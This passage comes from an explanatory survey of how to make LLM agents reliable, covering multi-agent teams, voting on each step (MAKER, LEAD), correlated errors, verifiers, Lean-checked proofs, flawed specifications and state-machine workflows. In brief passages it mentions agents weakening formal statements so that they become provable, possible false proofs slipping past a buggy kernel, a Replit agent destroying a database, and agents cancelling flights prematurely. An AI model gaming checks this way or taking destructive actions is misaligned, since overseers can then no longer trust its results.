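| Debate | 0.170 | $0.23 |
| Revision until the agents agree | 0.181 | $0.10 |

The order fits the concern that minority views get lost, because the two arrangements that push agents towards agreement did worst. Their forecasts were also the worst at distinguishing events that happened from events that didn't, as Nechepurenko and Shuvalov had predicted. However, none of the differences between arrangements was statistically significant, and Nechepurenko and Shuvalov estimate that confirming even the largest ones would take about 400 to 500 markets. The differences in cost are much more certain, and independent agents look like better value than an orchestrator or a debate.

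The experiment didn't compare the teams with an ordinary single agent, so it can't show whether any of them was an improvement on one. None of the teams beat the market price, which scored 0.152.

### Where teams help most

Teams help most when a task divides into independent parts, and Finance Agent is the clearest example. A single agent searched the news, opened company filings, and then explored one source after another without covering enough of them. In a team with a central orchestrator, one agent covered regulation and news, another covered the filings, and a third covered the effect on operations. The orchestrator then combined their findings. The gain of 28 percentage points is far larger than any gain from clearer role instructions in Cemri and colleagues' tests.

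Most of that gain didn't depend on agents correcting each other. Independent agents, which never communicated and whose outputs no one compared, still did 57% better than a single agent. Adding an orchestrator raised the gain to 80.8%. On this benchmark, then, teams helped mainly by covering more sources, and an orchestrator's planning and checking added a smaller but substantial improvement. The benchmark has only 50 questions, and the doubts about equal computation apply here too, since a single agent with a larger budget might also have covered more sources.

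Stronger models can also benefit from teams when agents can do many parts of a task at the same time. On BrowseComp-Plus, where agents can search different pages simultaneously, the best team raised Gemini 3 Pro's success rate from 36% to 50% and Gemini 3 Flash's from 34% to 48%, though GPT-5.2 rose only from 45% to 48%. Making a diorite wall can't be divided this way, because the agent has to know the recipe before moving the pieces and move the pieces before crafting the wall.

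## Can splitting a task and voting on each step remove errors?

Even when agents can't work in parallel, as with the diorite wall, a scaffold can split the task by giving each step to a fresh model call. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) used this approach in a system called MAKER. It solved the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without a mistake. For most of the reasoning models that Shojaee and colleagues tested on the same puzzle, accuracy had collapsed before nine disks.

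### How MAKER works

Each call to the model handles one move. The prompt contains the rules, the previous move, the current position of every disk and a strategy for choosing the next move. The strategy is to move the smallest disk one peg clockwise if the previous move did not involve it, and otherwise to make the only legal move that doesn't involve it. The model outputs a move and the resulting position. The prompt leaves out the rest of the run's history, so the context stays short and contains no earlier reasoning to imitate.

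For each move, the scaffold does the following:

1. It asks the model for an answer.
2. If the answer is longer than 750 tokens or breaks the required format, it throws the answer away and asks again.
3. Otherwise it counts the answer as one vote for that exact move and position.
4. It keeps asking until one answer is $k$ votes ahead of every other, then passes the winning position to the next step.

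Developers often write software to repair malformed answers. Meyerson and colleagues discard them instead, because they suspect that a model that gets the format wrong is also reasoning badly about the problem. This is practical here because replacing an answer takes only one short call.

### How many votes a million steps need

Suppose the model gives the right answer with probability $p$ and otherwise always gives the same wrong answer. This is the worst case for a vote, because the wrong votes never split. Take any sequence of votes in which the right answer wins by $k$. If we flip every vote, the wrong answer wins by $k$, and the sequence is less likely by a factor of $((1-p)/p)^k$. That factor is therefore the odds of a wrong result against a right one, so

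$$P(\text{correct vote}) = \frac{1}{1+\left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^k}.$$

If the votes on different steps are independent, the chance of completing all $s$ steps is

$$P(\text{whole task}) = \left[1+\left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^k\right]^{-s}.$$

With a step accuracy of 99%, the factor $(1-p)/p$ is 1/99. With a lead of two votes, the system would almost certainly fail to get through all 1,048,575 steps. A lead of three leaves about one wrong decision in 970,000 and about a 34% chance of getting through every step. A lead of four leaves one wrong decision in 96 million and raises that chance to about 99%.

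Each extra vote in the required lead makes a wrong decision 99 times rarer, so a task can be 99 times as long with the same chance of success. The required lead therefore grows only with the logarithm of the task's length, and a lead of five would be enough for about 104 million steps. A longer task needs a few more votes on each step, so the total number of votes grows slightly faster than the number of steps.

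Cost behaves very differently if each call covers several steps. Two samples now count as votes for the same answer only if they agree on every step in the batch. If $c$ is the cost of generating one step and each call covers $m$ steps, the expected cost is roughly

$$\frac{c\,s\,k}{p^{\,m-1}(2p-1)}.$$

At 99% accuracy, batches of ten steps cost about 9% more than single steps. Batches of 100 cost 2.7 times as much, and batches of 1,000 cost about 23,000 times as much. So under this formula, batches should be small, but they don't have to be single steps when the model is accurate. The formula also assumes that step accuracy stays the same in longer calls, which is optimistic.

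### The million-step run

Meyerson and colleagues first measured how often various models got a single step wrong, then calculated the vote lead and budget each would need for a 95% chance of solving the puzzle.

| Model | Errors per step | Lead needed | Projected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.22% | 3 | $3,500 |
| o3-mini (a reasoning model) | 0.18% | 3 | $9,400 |
| gpt-oss-20B | 3.58% | 6 | $1,700 |
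| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 18.39% | 12 | $71,200 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 35.71% | 29 | $41,900 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 100% | none suffices | – |

They chose GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model that doesn't reason before answering. The open model gpt-oss-20B would have been cheaper, but its hosting service was less dependable. With a step accuracy of 99.78% and no voting, half of all runs would contain an error within about 315 steps. The formula gives a 0.6% chance of completing the puzzle with a lead of two votes, and a 98.9% chance with a lead of three.

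The run with $k = 3$ made no errors. Nearly all of its cost came from the first three rounds of voting, after which the number of undecided steps fell exponentially, as the theory predicts. Meyerson and colleagues report only one full run, so they haven't measured how often the system succeeds. Even so, the result strongly supports Dao and colleagues' general claim that design matters, because a different scaffold took the same model from hundreds of steps to a million.

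### What discarding answers achieved

For the first two rounds of votes, the researchers let the model write up to 2,048 tokens to see what the length limit would remove. Answers longer than about 700 tokens were wrong roughly 10% of the time, compared with about 0.1% for shorter ones. But these long answers were rare, and discarding them hardly changed the average error rate.

Discarding long and malformed answers had a larger effect on errors that samples share. If errors were independent, the first two votes should both be wrong on at most one or two steps in the whole run. The actual number was much higher when the scaffold accepted long answers, and higher still when software also repaired malformed ones. Discarding both kinds reduced the number. This comparison reuses votes from the one successful run, so it doesn't show that the run would have failed without discarding.

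The format check in the published code also enforces a rule of the puzzle, because it accepts a position only if it contains each of the 20 disks exactly once. Part of the benefit may have come from this knowledge of the puzzle rather than from malformed text being a sign of confusion.

Step 10,241 took 18 votes, far more than any other step. In the two wrong answers the paper reproduces, the model mistook the bottom disk of a peg for the top one and moved disk 13 illegally. The two answers contain the same wrong move but different resulting positions, so MAKER counted them as separate candidates. If it had compared only the moves, their votes would have combined against the right answer. Both positions also have a larger disk on top of a smaller one, so a few lines of code that checked the rules could have rejected them without a vote.

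### Steps where the wrong answer is likeliest

Voting can make a step less accurate. If the right answer has a probability of 40% and a single wrong answer has the other 60%, voting until one answer leads by three votes selects the right one 23% of the time, and requiring a lead of ten selects it only 2% of the time. One such step is enough to make a million-step run fail, even if the model's average accuracy is excellent.

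In *LEAD*, Pushkin and Abbé (2026) found steps of this kind in Checkers Jumping, another puzzle that Shojaee and colleagues used. Two blocks of $n$ coloured pieces have to swap places along a single row, which takes $(n+1)^2-1$ moves. As in MAKER, the prompt supplied the strategy and each call handled one move. The models made almost no errors on most steps, but on a few they were wrong more than half the time, usually because they miscounted a long run of identical pieces when writing out the new board.

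The table shows how often each method solved the puzzle. LEAD is the remedy that Pushkin and Abbé propose.

| Model and $n$ | One sample per step | Voting with a lead of 3 | LEAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini, 11 | 14% | 76% | 100% |
| o4-mini, 13 | 0% | 0% | 76% |
| GPT-5.2, 14 | 36% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5.2, 15 | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| GPT-5.2, 16 | 4% | 96% | 100% |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking, 14 | 0% | 100% | 84% |
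| Qwen3-235B-Thinking, 16 | 0% | 0% | 60% |

In the most telling results, GPT-5.2 with voting nearly always solved the puzzle with 16 pieces a side but never the one with 15, although the larger puzzle takes 33 more moves. Success depended on whether the run passed through a position that the model usually got wrong, so measuring accuracy on a random sample of steps could easily miss it.

LEAD gives the model slightly more context. It first takes several single-step answers and accepts them if they all agree. If they don't, it has the model write out the next eight moves from both the current position and the previous one, then takes a vote among the moves these sequences give for the disputed step. On GPT-5.2's hardest step, the model was right half the time when it started there, but right in every sample when it started two moves earlier. The method used about five times as many tokens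 as plain voting. Unanimous wrong answers never trigger the longer check, and they were so common with GPT-5.2 at 17 pieces and Qwen at 16 that Pushkin and Abbé had to draw 70 initial answers per step instead of 17 or 16.

### When samples share their errors

The formula for a whole task also assumes that each vote is independent. Meyerson and colleagues tested this by running GPT-4.1 mini twice on 10,000 random steps, and no step went wrong in both runs. This supports the assumption, but each run would have contained only about 22 errors, too few to reveal rare problem steps like step 10,241.

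On harder questions, errors often coincide. *Model Capability Dominates* (2026), a study of competition mathematics, uses a standard formula for the number of independent votes that $N$ correlated votes are worth:

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1+(N-1)\rho},$$

where $\rho$ is the average correlation between the errors of two attempts. With $\rho = 0.3$, eight votes are worth 2.6, and no number of votes is worth more than 3.3. Giving each attempt a different problem-solving strategy in its prompt, which should have made the errors more varied, did not help. Switching to a larger model improved the score far more than any change of prompt.

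Reasoning may increase this overlap. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, collected 74,944 answers from the same models with reasoning switched on and off. In all ten comparisons, two wrong answers were more likely to match when reasoning was on. A vote can also do worse than a single answer. In *Disagreement-Based Cross-Model Routing for Implicit Video Question Answering* (2026), a majority vote over three runs of Google's Gemini scored 77.4 on questions about videos, while a single ordinary call scored 78.5.

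Using different models is an obvious remedy, but the evidence for it is mixed. Pushkin and Abbé found that the hard steps in Checkers Jumping were largely different for each model, so models might outvote each other's mistakes. But in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, even though at least one model was right on 98.4%. Perhaps models learn the same misconceptions about law from similar training data, while mistakes in copying a row of checkers depend more on the individual model.

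### The Six Sigma Agent

*The Six Sigma Agent* (Patel, Surendira and colleagues, 2026) makes a much bolder claim for voting. It describes a system for business tasks such as checking invoices and routing support tickets. A planner splits each task into small actions, and five agents running various inexpensive models carry out each action. Software then groups answers with similar meanings and picks the largest group, calling up to eight more agents if the vote is unclear. The paper reports 3.4 errors per million actions, the "Six Sigma" standard in manufacturing, and calls this a 14,700-fold improvement on a single agent. The main weakness of this claim is that agents can make the same errors.

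According to the paper's own appendix, these error rates come from a formula. If each of $n$ agents errs independently with probability $e$, the chance that a majority is wrong is

$$\sum_{j=\lceil n/2\rceil}^{n}\binom{n}{j}e^{j}(1-e)^{n-j}.$$

For five agents with a 5% error rate, the formula gives a combined error rate of 0.116%, as the paper states. For 13 agents it gives about 1.0 errors per million, so the reported 3.4 per million is the manufacturing target, not the formula's result. Confirming such a low rate by experiment would take millions of actions with known answers, and the paper describes no such test.

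The calculation also doesn't match the system. Under the published rule, voting stops as soon as 60% of the agents agree. If three of the first five give the same wrong answer, the system accepts it without calling the other eight, so they have no chance to correct it.

The reported votes also don't look like independent 5% errors, which the simple formula assumes. At that rate, two or more of five agents should be wrong on about 2.3% of actions, but Patel and colleagues report contested votes on about 11%. Some of those actions may have been harder than average, or the software may have put equivalent answers into different groups.

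The paper models correlated errors by supposing that all the agents share one outcome with probability $\rho$ and otherwise err independently. If each agent's error rate is $e$, the error rate after voting is at least $\rho e$, however many agents vote. Patel and colleagues report a correlation of 0.08 between different model families, which gives an error rate of at least $0.08 \times 0.05 = 0.4\%$, or 4,000 errors per million. But they conclude that the system could tolerate a correlation of about 0.99. They appear to have made an algebra mistake, because their formula gives one minus the correct limit. Solving their equation for 13 agents gives a maximum correlation of about 0.00005.

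The figure of 4,000 depends on that particular model of how errors are shared. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (Anchan and Sen, 2026) shows that correlation alone determines only a range for the error rate that remains after many votes. For these numbers, the range is zero to about 1.8%. Finding where a real system falls in that range requires measuring how often most of its agents fail on the same action.

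### Who supplies the steps?

MAKER's prompt told the model exactly how to choose each move, so the experiment tested execution, not planning. A short program can also solve the Tower of Hanoi perfectly. Meyerson and colleagues reply that they chose the puzzle to study long chains of model calls, and it works well for that. But unlike most work, the puzzle has a known right way to divide it, and each step has one correct answer that software can match character by character. Ordinary code can often handle tasks with both features. Voting would be more valuable for steps that need a language model, such as reading a contract, but two correct summaries of a clause will rarely match exactly. Grouping answers by meaning, as the Six Sigma Agent does, introduces other errors, since the software may rate two invoice totals that differ by one digit as almost identical.

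In a preliminary experiment, Meyerson and colleagues also had the model divide the task. Some calls proposed ways to split a multiplication problem into two simpler ones, other calls voted on the proposals, and the process repeated on each part. With enough votes, GPT-4.1 mini solved all the five-digit problems tested and about 95% of the six-digit ones. This shows that voting can apply to planning too, though multiplication has exact answers and well-known methods.

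Agents often split less tidy tasks, but usually without such safeguards. In *OneDayAgent* (2026), a planner turns an everyday request into an ordered list of subtasks, each producing a short answer to pass on. If the planner leaves out a requirement, voting within the subtasks can't restore it.

How well a task is divided can matter a great deal. Anchan and Sen cite a study by Jwalapuram and colleagues of a task in which investors' transactions are hidden in long tables of prices. When an expert designed the split, GPT-5's score rose from 57.0 to 96.5. Automated multi-agent frameworks gained at most 6.6 points on the same task, at roughly two to five times the cost.

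Information can also get lost between steps. MAKER passes on the complete position of the disks, so the next call has everything it needs. Most agents would have to pass on a summary, and Anchan and Sen point out that even perfect voting can't recover what a summary omits. If each handoff has a one-in-a-million chance of losing something essential, a million-step task succeeds only about 37% of the time.

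On shorter tasks, splitting can help even when the handoffs are imperfect. Anchan and Sen had gpt-oss-20B keep a running balance through a list of transactions, some of which referred back to earlier ones. They used a chain of agents, each of which handled five transactions and then wrote a note for the next. Without any voting, the chain was more accurate than a single agent on lists of 20, 50 and 100 transactions. But splitting helps only if the model can do the short steps reliably. GPT-4o improved only from 22.1 to 22.6 with the same expert division that helped GPT-5 so much.

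## When can an external checker guarantee an agent's result?

Voting on each step selects the model's most common answer, which may still be wrong. A verifier accepts or rejects an output using a test that is separate from the process that produced it, such as running a program or replaying a proof. With a good enough test, an unreliable model can produce a reliable result, but the guarantee covers only what the test checks.

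### Can a model check its own work?

The simplest way to check an answer is to have the model that wrote it review it. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) studied this as "intrinsic self-correction", in which a model reviews its first answer with no outside feedback. On reasoning tasks, the models of the time struggled to fix their mistakes this way and sometimes performed worse afterward.

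A review can do harm because it can also spoil right answers. Suppose a model is right with probability $p$, and its review fixes a share $g$ of wrong answers and spoils a share $h$ of right ones. Accuracy then changes by

$$(1-p)\,g - p\,h .$$

When a model with 90% accuracy revises its answers, fixing 30% of the wrong ones adds 3 percentage points, but spoiling 5% of the right ones subtracts 4.5. To break even, the model must be at least nine times as likely to fix a wrong answer as to spoil a right one, and at 99% accuracy it must be 99 times as likely. Outside feedback helps mainly by lowering $h$, the chance of spoiling a right answer, because a model is less likely to rewrite a program that has just passed its tests.

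*Large Language Models have Intrinsic Self-Correction Ability* (2024) disputes the 2023 finding. Newer models that reason before answering cope better with their own mistakes. In the running-total experiments by Sinha and colleagues, such models stayed accurate after a history full of errors. But those experiments measured only whether the next sum was right, and a model can add correctly to a wrong total without detecting the earlier error. The self-check that Kalai and colleagues tested withheld doubtful answers but didn't correct them.

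A reviewer is also of little use if it shares the author's misconceptions. Suppose a model gets 10% of answers wrong, and someone fixes every error that a reviewer catches. If the reviewer catches nine in ten errors of every kind, 1% of answers are still wrong. But if half of the errors come from a belief that the reviewer shares, it misses all of those and catches nine in ten of the rest, so 5.5% of answers are still wrong. A second reviewer with the same belief lowers this only to 5.05%.

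The same problem can affect software tests. *The Prover Is the Judge* (2026), on security software written by coding agents, warns that an agent that writes both the code and its tests can satisfy both with one wrong assumption. If the agent misreads a 14-day refund period as calendar days when the policy means working days, it may write a faulty program and a test that the program passes. Running the test is a real external check, but the test itself contains the agent's error.

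### Propose, test, try again

Kambhampati and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks*, propose leaving the final decision to something other than a language model. Their position is that language models cannot plan by themselves, but are good at suggesting candidate plans and supplying approximate knowledge. An external verifier then tests each plan against a formal model of the task, which lists the possible actions, what each one requires and what it changes. The loop runs as follows:

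1. The language model proposes a plan.
2. The verifier tests the plan.
3. If the plan fails, the scaffold adds the reason to the prompt and the language model tries again.
4. If the plan passes, the system uses it. If attempts run out, the system returns no plan.

Suppose the household agent that tried to clean a knife at a countertop has this plan: take the knife from countertop 2, clean it and put it on countertop 1. The verifier simulates the plan and finds that the agent must be at the sink to clean the knife, so the model adds a trip to the sink. The verifier then finds that the agent is still at the sink when it tries to put the knife on countertop 1. The model adds a trip to countertop 1, and the third plan passes.

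Two properties determine what such a loop can promise. A verifier is sound if every output it accepts is correct, and complete if it accepts every correct output. If $C$ is the set of correct outputs and $V(x) = 1$ means that the verifier accepts $x$, then

$$\text{sound: } V(x)=1 \Rightarrow x \in C, \qquad \text{complete: } x \in C \Rightarrow V(x)=1 .$$

Neither soundness nor completeness is enough on its own, because a verifier that rejects everything is sound and one that accepts everything is complete. Even with both, the loop can fail to find a plan, because the model may never propose a correct one.

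A loop that checks up to $k$ attempts with a sound and complete verifier succeeds whenever at least one attempt is correct, because the verifier identifies a correct one. Its chance of success is therefore pass@k.

Retrying becomes risky when the verifier is unsound. If it accepts every correct answer and also a share $u$ of wrong ones, the share of accepted answers that are wrong is

$$\frac{(1-p)\,u}{p+(1-p)\,u}.$$

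Suppose the verifier accepts a wrong answer with probability $u$ = 1%. If the model is right half the time, about 1% of accepted answers are wrong. If it is right on only one attempt in 100, about 50% are wrong, and at one in 1,000, about 91% are. The loop keeps generating candidates until the verifier accepts one, and on a hard task most accepted candidates are mistakes the verifier can't detect. Ordinary software tests are unsound in this sense, since a program can pass all of them and still fail on an input nobody tried. An agent that needed 200 attempts to pass a test suite therefore deserves more suspicion than one that passed at once.

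The case for verifiers has held up better than the claim that language models can't plan. Agents now complete many software tasks that take a person hours, which is hard to do without workable plans. But a better planner only raises $p$, so anyone who needs a guarantee on a particular plan still has to get it from a test.

### Seventeen million lines of proof

Mathematics offers the strongest example of such a guarantee. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof, found with Claude, of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. Lean's kernel, a comparatively small program, accepts a step only if it follows from definitions, axioms or results that the kernel has already accepted. A day later, the Lean community blog's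 *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof as correct.

If a model wrote each line of this proof correctly with a probability of 99.9999%, the chance of completing all 17 million lines without an error would be about four in 100 million. The model doesn't need to get every line right the first time, because the kernel rejects any invalid step and the model has to try something else. Kleppmann (2025) made this argument a year earlier in *Prediction*, writing that it doesn't matter if models "hallucinate nonsense" in proofs because the checker will reject any invalid one.

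Langley (2026) argues in *We have proof automation now* that once a theorem is stated correctly, it matters only that a proof exists, at least in theory, and not what the proof contains. So nobody has to trust Claude or follow its reasoning to know that the result holds, and understanding can come later. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, offers a 265-page draft guide for human readers. The guide still relies on thirteen hypotheses that it doesn't prove, while the Lean proof has no such gaps.

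What people do have to check is the claim itself. In Lean, the Riemann hypothesis takes one line, which in ordinary notation reads

$$\zeta(s)=0,\ \ s \neq 1,\ \ s \notin \{-2,-4,-6,\ldots\} \ \Longrightarrow\ \operatorname{Re}(s)=\tfrac{1}{2}$$

for every complex number $s$, where $\zeta$ is the Riemann zeta function. This definition was already part of Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, and experts had vetted it. Two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem is exactly that statement. Dozens of people also compiled the code.

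*Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) reports that the theorem depends only on Lean's three standard axioms, which rules out an extra assumption hidden somewhere in the 175,187 files. Checking a proof can also take far less work than finding it. An independently written kernel, nanoda, checked the whole exported proof in under 28 minutes on 80 processor threads, and another, con-leche, took about three minutes on 64.

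### Who checks the checker?

A kernel is software and can have bugs. De Moura (2026) reports in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* that AI agents are very effective at finding vulnerabilities, including in Lean's own kernel. The project published two postmortems on such bugs in August 2026. Such a bug is especially dangerous when a model is searching for any proof that passes the check, because the model could find a false proof that the kernel accepts.

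Lean's developers responded by adding more kernels and proving properties of them. One of these kernels, Con-leche, comes with a proof that it can't accept a false theorem, provided that the set theory behind the proof is consistent. Claude wrote both the kernel and the proof under close human supervision, and Lean's official kernel checked the proof. A bug in the compiler that turns Con-leche's code into a running program could still cause errors, so the developers made a version in Rust, which uses a different compiler.

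Checking a result with several kernels is like taking a vote among samples from one language model, but there is better reason to expect the kernels' errors to be independent. The samples can all contain the same error, while two kernels written by different programmers in different languages are unlikely to have bugs that let through the same false step.

The kernels were sound but not always complete. The versions of con-leche and its Rust counterpart that came with Lean at the time could not check the Riemann proof because they didn't support one construction in it. A newer version of con-leche supported it and accepted the proof. Another checker, lean4lean, timed out on five files and passed them once Sutherland raised the time limit. These failures took some time to resolve, but accepting a single wrong proof would have made the whole exercise worthless.

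### Proofs about software

Programs can also have proofs, but until recently writing them took too much work for most projects. The best-known example is seL4, an operating-system kernel of about 8,700 lines of C, whose developers proved that the code does exactly what its specification requires. Langley cites the developers' report that the proofs took about ten times as long as design and implementation.

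In October 2026, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* reported proofs by Claude about the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. The work, a collaboration with the company Theorem, took a few weeks and started from existing fuzz tests, which feed a program large numbers of generated inputs and look for crashes. A proof can cover every input up to a set size, rather than only those a fuzz test tries.

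EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports proofs that 239 test programs built from those libraries exit normally on any input under 64 MB, with no crash, memory error or failed assertion (a condition that the programmer wrote into the code). The proofs assume a single-threaded program with a fixed amount of memory, running on a mathematical model of Linux and a RISC-V processor. In some cases Claude first had to fix bugs, so those proofs apply to the repaired code.

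This is a strong result about a narrow property. An image library that turned every photograph black could still satisfy the property if the library never crashed and the test contained no assertion about the image. The proofs also don't cover parts of a library that the tests never call.

In *AlphaProof Code*, Google DeepMind (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) used a richer specification to try to prove security properties of the code behind the messaging app Signal, including that only the right people can read a message. One agent wrote the specifications with human guidance. Other agents then searched for proofs on their own, and the system accepted a proof only if Lean's kernel verified it against the approved specification.

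The agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof. These proofs rest on about 26,000 lines that people have to trust, which describe the security properties and the processor's behaviour. According to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026), the proofs cover a test program for one-to-one sessions and messaging, but not the rest of Signal's library.

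### Checks before an action

Agents that issue refunds or send messages rarely produce anything like a theorem, but a scaffold can still test an action before carrying it out. Computer scientists describe such tests with a triple,

$$\{P\}\; a \;\{Q\},$$

which means that if the precondition $P$ holds before action $a$, the postcondition $Q$ holds when it finishes. A contract for a tool lists these conditions along with the type of each input. The table shows what one might contain for an airline's refund tool.

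| Kind of check | Example | A mistake that gets past it |
|---|---|---|
| Type | The amount is a positive number and the booking code has six characters | A valid code that belongs to another passenger |
| Precondition | The booking belongs to this customer, who has paid and hasn't had a refund | The ticket was non-refundable |
| Business rule | The fare allows a refund, and the amount is no more than the price paid | The customer wanted a different flight instead |
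| Postcondition | The account shows exactly one refund afterwards | None of this kind, but the money has already gone |

A precondition check helps most when it reads the state of the world rather than the agent's belief about it. If the refund tool looks up the booking in the airline's database, the agent can't refund a payment it hallucinated. If the tool instead relies on the model to confirm that the customer has paid, the check only repeats the belief that caused the error.

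The check also needs an independent record of the goal. To block the misdirected password, software needed both the name on the open chat, Mike, and the name of the password's intended recipient, Mark. A scaffold that stored the list of recipients and passwords as data, outside the model's control, could have compared the two names.

Some rules have to cover the agent's whole history of actions to catch harm that builds up over many small steps. An agent might keep every refund within a $100 limit and still pay a customer $50 twenty times, unless another rule limits the total refunded per booking.

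Strict rules can also block valid actions. A check that wrongly blocks 1% of them interrupts a run of 200 valid actions twice on average. Having a person review each blocked action may be acceptable for bank transfers but intolerable for document editing. If a block ends the run, most long runs will fail even when the agent makes no mistakes.

Measurements of such checks are less developed than the proofs. The fault-injection tests by Huang, Ru and colleagues used scripted actions, so they don't show how often the same rules would obstruct a real agent or how well a model would recover after a refusal.

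### When the specification is wrong

A specification is an exact statement of what a correct output must satisfy, and no verifier can tell whether it matches what people want. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), on a blog about formal mathematics, gives an example that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem:

$$\forall\, a,b,c,n \in \mathbb{N}: \quad n \ge 3 \;\Rightarrow\; a^n + b^n \neq c^n .$$

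In Lean, the natural numbers include zero, so $0^3 + 0^3 = 0^3$ makes this statement false. Lean still accepts it as well-formed. The mistake would become apparent when nobody could prove the statement.

A formal statement that mistranslates the original claim is more dangerous when it is easy to prove. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) describes a test in which an AI system had to translate into Lean the deliberately false claim that if $3^x = 5$, then $3^{x+2} = 51$ (the correct value is 45). The system declared $x$ to be a natural number. No natural number satisfies $3^x = 5$, and anything follows from an impossible assumption, so the false claim became provable. A kernel would correctly accept the proof, but the proof would not show whether the original claim is true.

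A proof checker can verify a theorem that isn't the one readers care about. OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers in October 2026, and 290 of their theorems came with Lean code. According to Xena, the code for around 38 of these doesn't state the paper's main result, though OpenAI never claimed that it did. One paper proves an algebra conjecture that had been open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is a corollary from the same paper. The Lean code still adds evidence where it matches the main result. OpenAI has retracted three of the papers because of a sign error, and none of those three had Lean code.

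Reading the statement can be a large job in itself. The company Axiom produced a machine-checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups, one of the longest theorems in mathematics. Its statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions in an AI-written library. Xena had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all of them carefully.

Leaving the specification to a model brings back shared errors. Tolmach and Klaus cite a study in which an agent got 89.5% of graduate-level statements to compile in Lean, but only 60.5% were faithful to the original. In another, models' formal descriptions of existing software scored close to 100% for syntax but about 46% for matching what the code does. One description, supposedly of a particular database program, was essentially copied from the appendix of a well-known paper on the general method. An agent rewarded for finishing proofs also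 has an incentive to weaken the statement until it becomes provable.

Many tasks have no complete specification. Software can confirm that a restaurant exists, is open on Sunday and has a step-free entrance, but deciding whether elderly relatives will enjoy it takes judgement. Most of the office work on which newer models still fall short also requires judgement. A verifier can guarantee the checkable parts of such tasks, but a person or another model has to judge the rest.

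Even a perfect specification describes only a model of the world. *Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean* (2026) lists the assumptions behind its proofs, including that two tools correctly translate the program into Lean. Its proofs about the Rust code also don't cover secrets leaked through computation time. *The Prover Is the Judge* notes that its proofs apply to the source code, while the computer runs the output of an unverified compiler.

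The weakest part of a check on an agent is often the observation it relies on. Lemkin's Replit agent saw what looked like an empty database before it ran the command that destroyed the data. A rule allowing that command only on an empty database would have approved it if it had relied on the same faulty reading. Tolmach and Klaus suggest running a formal model and the real program on the same inputs and comparing the results. This catches some mismatches with little effort, but it can't prove that the two always agree.

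## When does a fixed workflow outperform an agent that chooses its own steps?

A verifier checks an output regardless of how the model produced it. A fixed workflow controls how the model produces the output by setting the order of the steps in code. This prevents some mistakes, but someone has to know the right steps in advance.

### A workflow as a state machine

Engineers often write a workflow as a state machine. The system is always in one of a fixed set of states, and each state has a list of permitted transitions to other states. An event, such as a tool's result, triggers a transition. In *SHERPA* (2025), a framework for building such systems, a transition can also have a guard condition, which is a test that must pass before the system can take it. Suppose we write each transition in the set $\mathcal{T}$ as a start state $s$, an event $e$, a guard $g$ and a destination $s'$. If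 $B$ is what the agent currently believes, the possible next states are

$$\{\, s' : (s, e, g, s') \in \mathcal{T} \ \text{ and } \ g(B) = \text{true} \,\}.$$

If only one next step is available, the code moves to it. If there are several, SHERPA can have the model choose among them. If there are none, the workflow is stuck, so a careful designer adds a default route, usually to a person.

*MarkovSim* (2026) is a simple example of using a state machine to limit an agent, in this case one for engineering simulations. In the "generation" state, the model writes the next modelling operations, and the system then moves to "verification". If a check fails, the model revises its work in the "refinement" state, and the system returns to verification. The system can also pause to ask the engineer. If the agent itself fails, it enters an "exception" state from which it can resume. Within each state,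 the model still reasons and calls tools freely.

### A refund with a condition attached

An airline's customer service workflow could start by sorting messages into general questions, refund requests and technical problems, as Anthropic suggests in its guide for developers. A refund request would then go through these states.

| State | The model's job | If it succeeds | If it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
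| Look up | Find the booking code in the message | Check | Ask the customer once, then a person |
| Check | None; code compares the fare with the rules | Refund or refuse | A person |
| Refund | None; code makes the payment | Confirm | Confirm that no money has moved, retry once, then a person |
| Confirm | Write to the customer | End | Rewrite the message from the payment record |

Now a customer writes, "Refund my Thursday flight, unless you can move me to Friday." The designer didn't anticipate conditional requests, so the model reasonably labels this one a refund. The fare allows it, and the payment goes through. Because every check passes, the workflow never sends the request to a person, and the customer loses a trip they wanted to keep.

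An agent that chooses its own steps could look for a Friday seat first and refund the ticket only if there isn't one. But it could also cancel the Thursday seat before discovering that Friday is full. Seven models in the *AgentAbstain* tests made a similar mistake by cancelling a flight too early.

*Separable Pathways for Causal Reasoning* (2026) describes this as a general limit of existing state machines for agents, whose states are set before the run and can't change in response to what the agent finds. *PolicyGuide* (2026) offers a compromise. The agent talks freely with the customer, while a separate model call keeps a list of open requests and follows each one through a graph of the company's policy, stopping at the first condition the evidence doesn't satisfy. The system would still have to detect that the refund depends on the rebooking.

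How often such cases occur decides which design is better. If a workflow's success rate is higher by $a$ on ordinary requests, and a free agent's is higher by $b$ on unforeseen ones, the workflow succeeds more often overall as long as the share of unforeseen requests is below

$$u^* = \frac{a}{a+b}.$$

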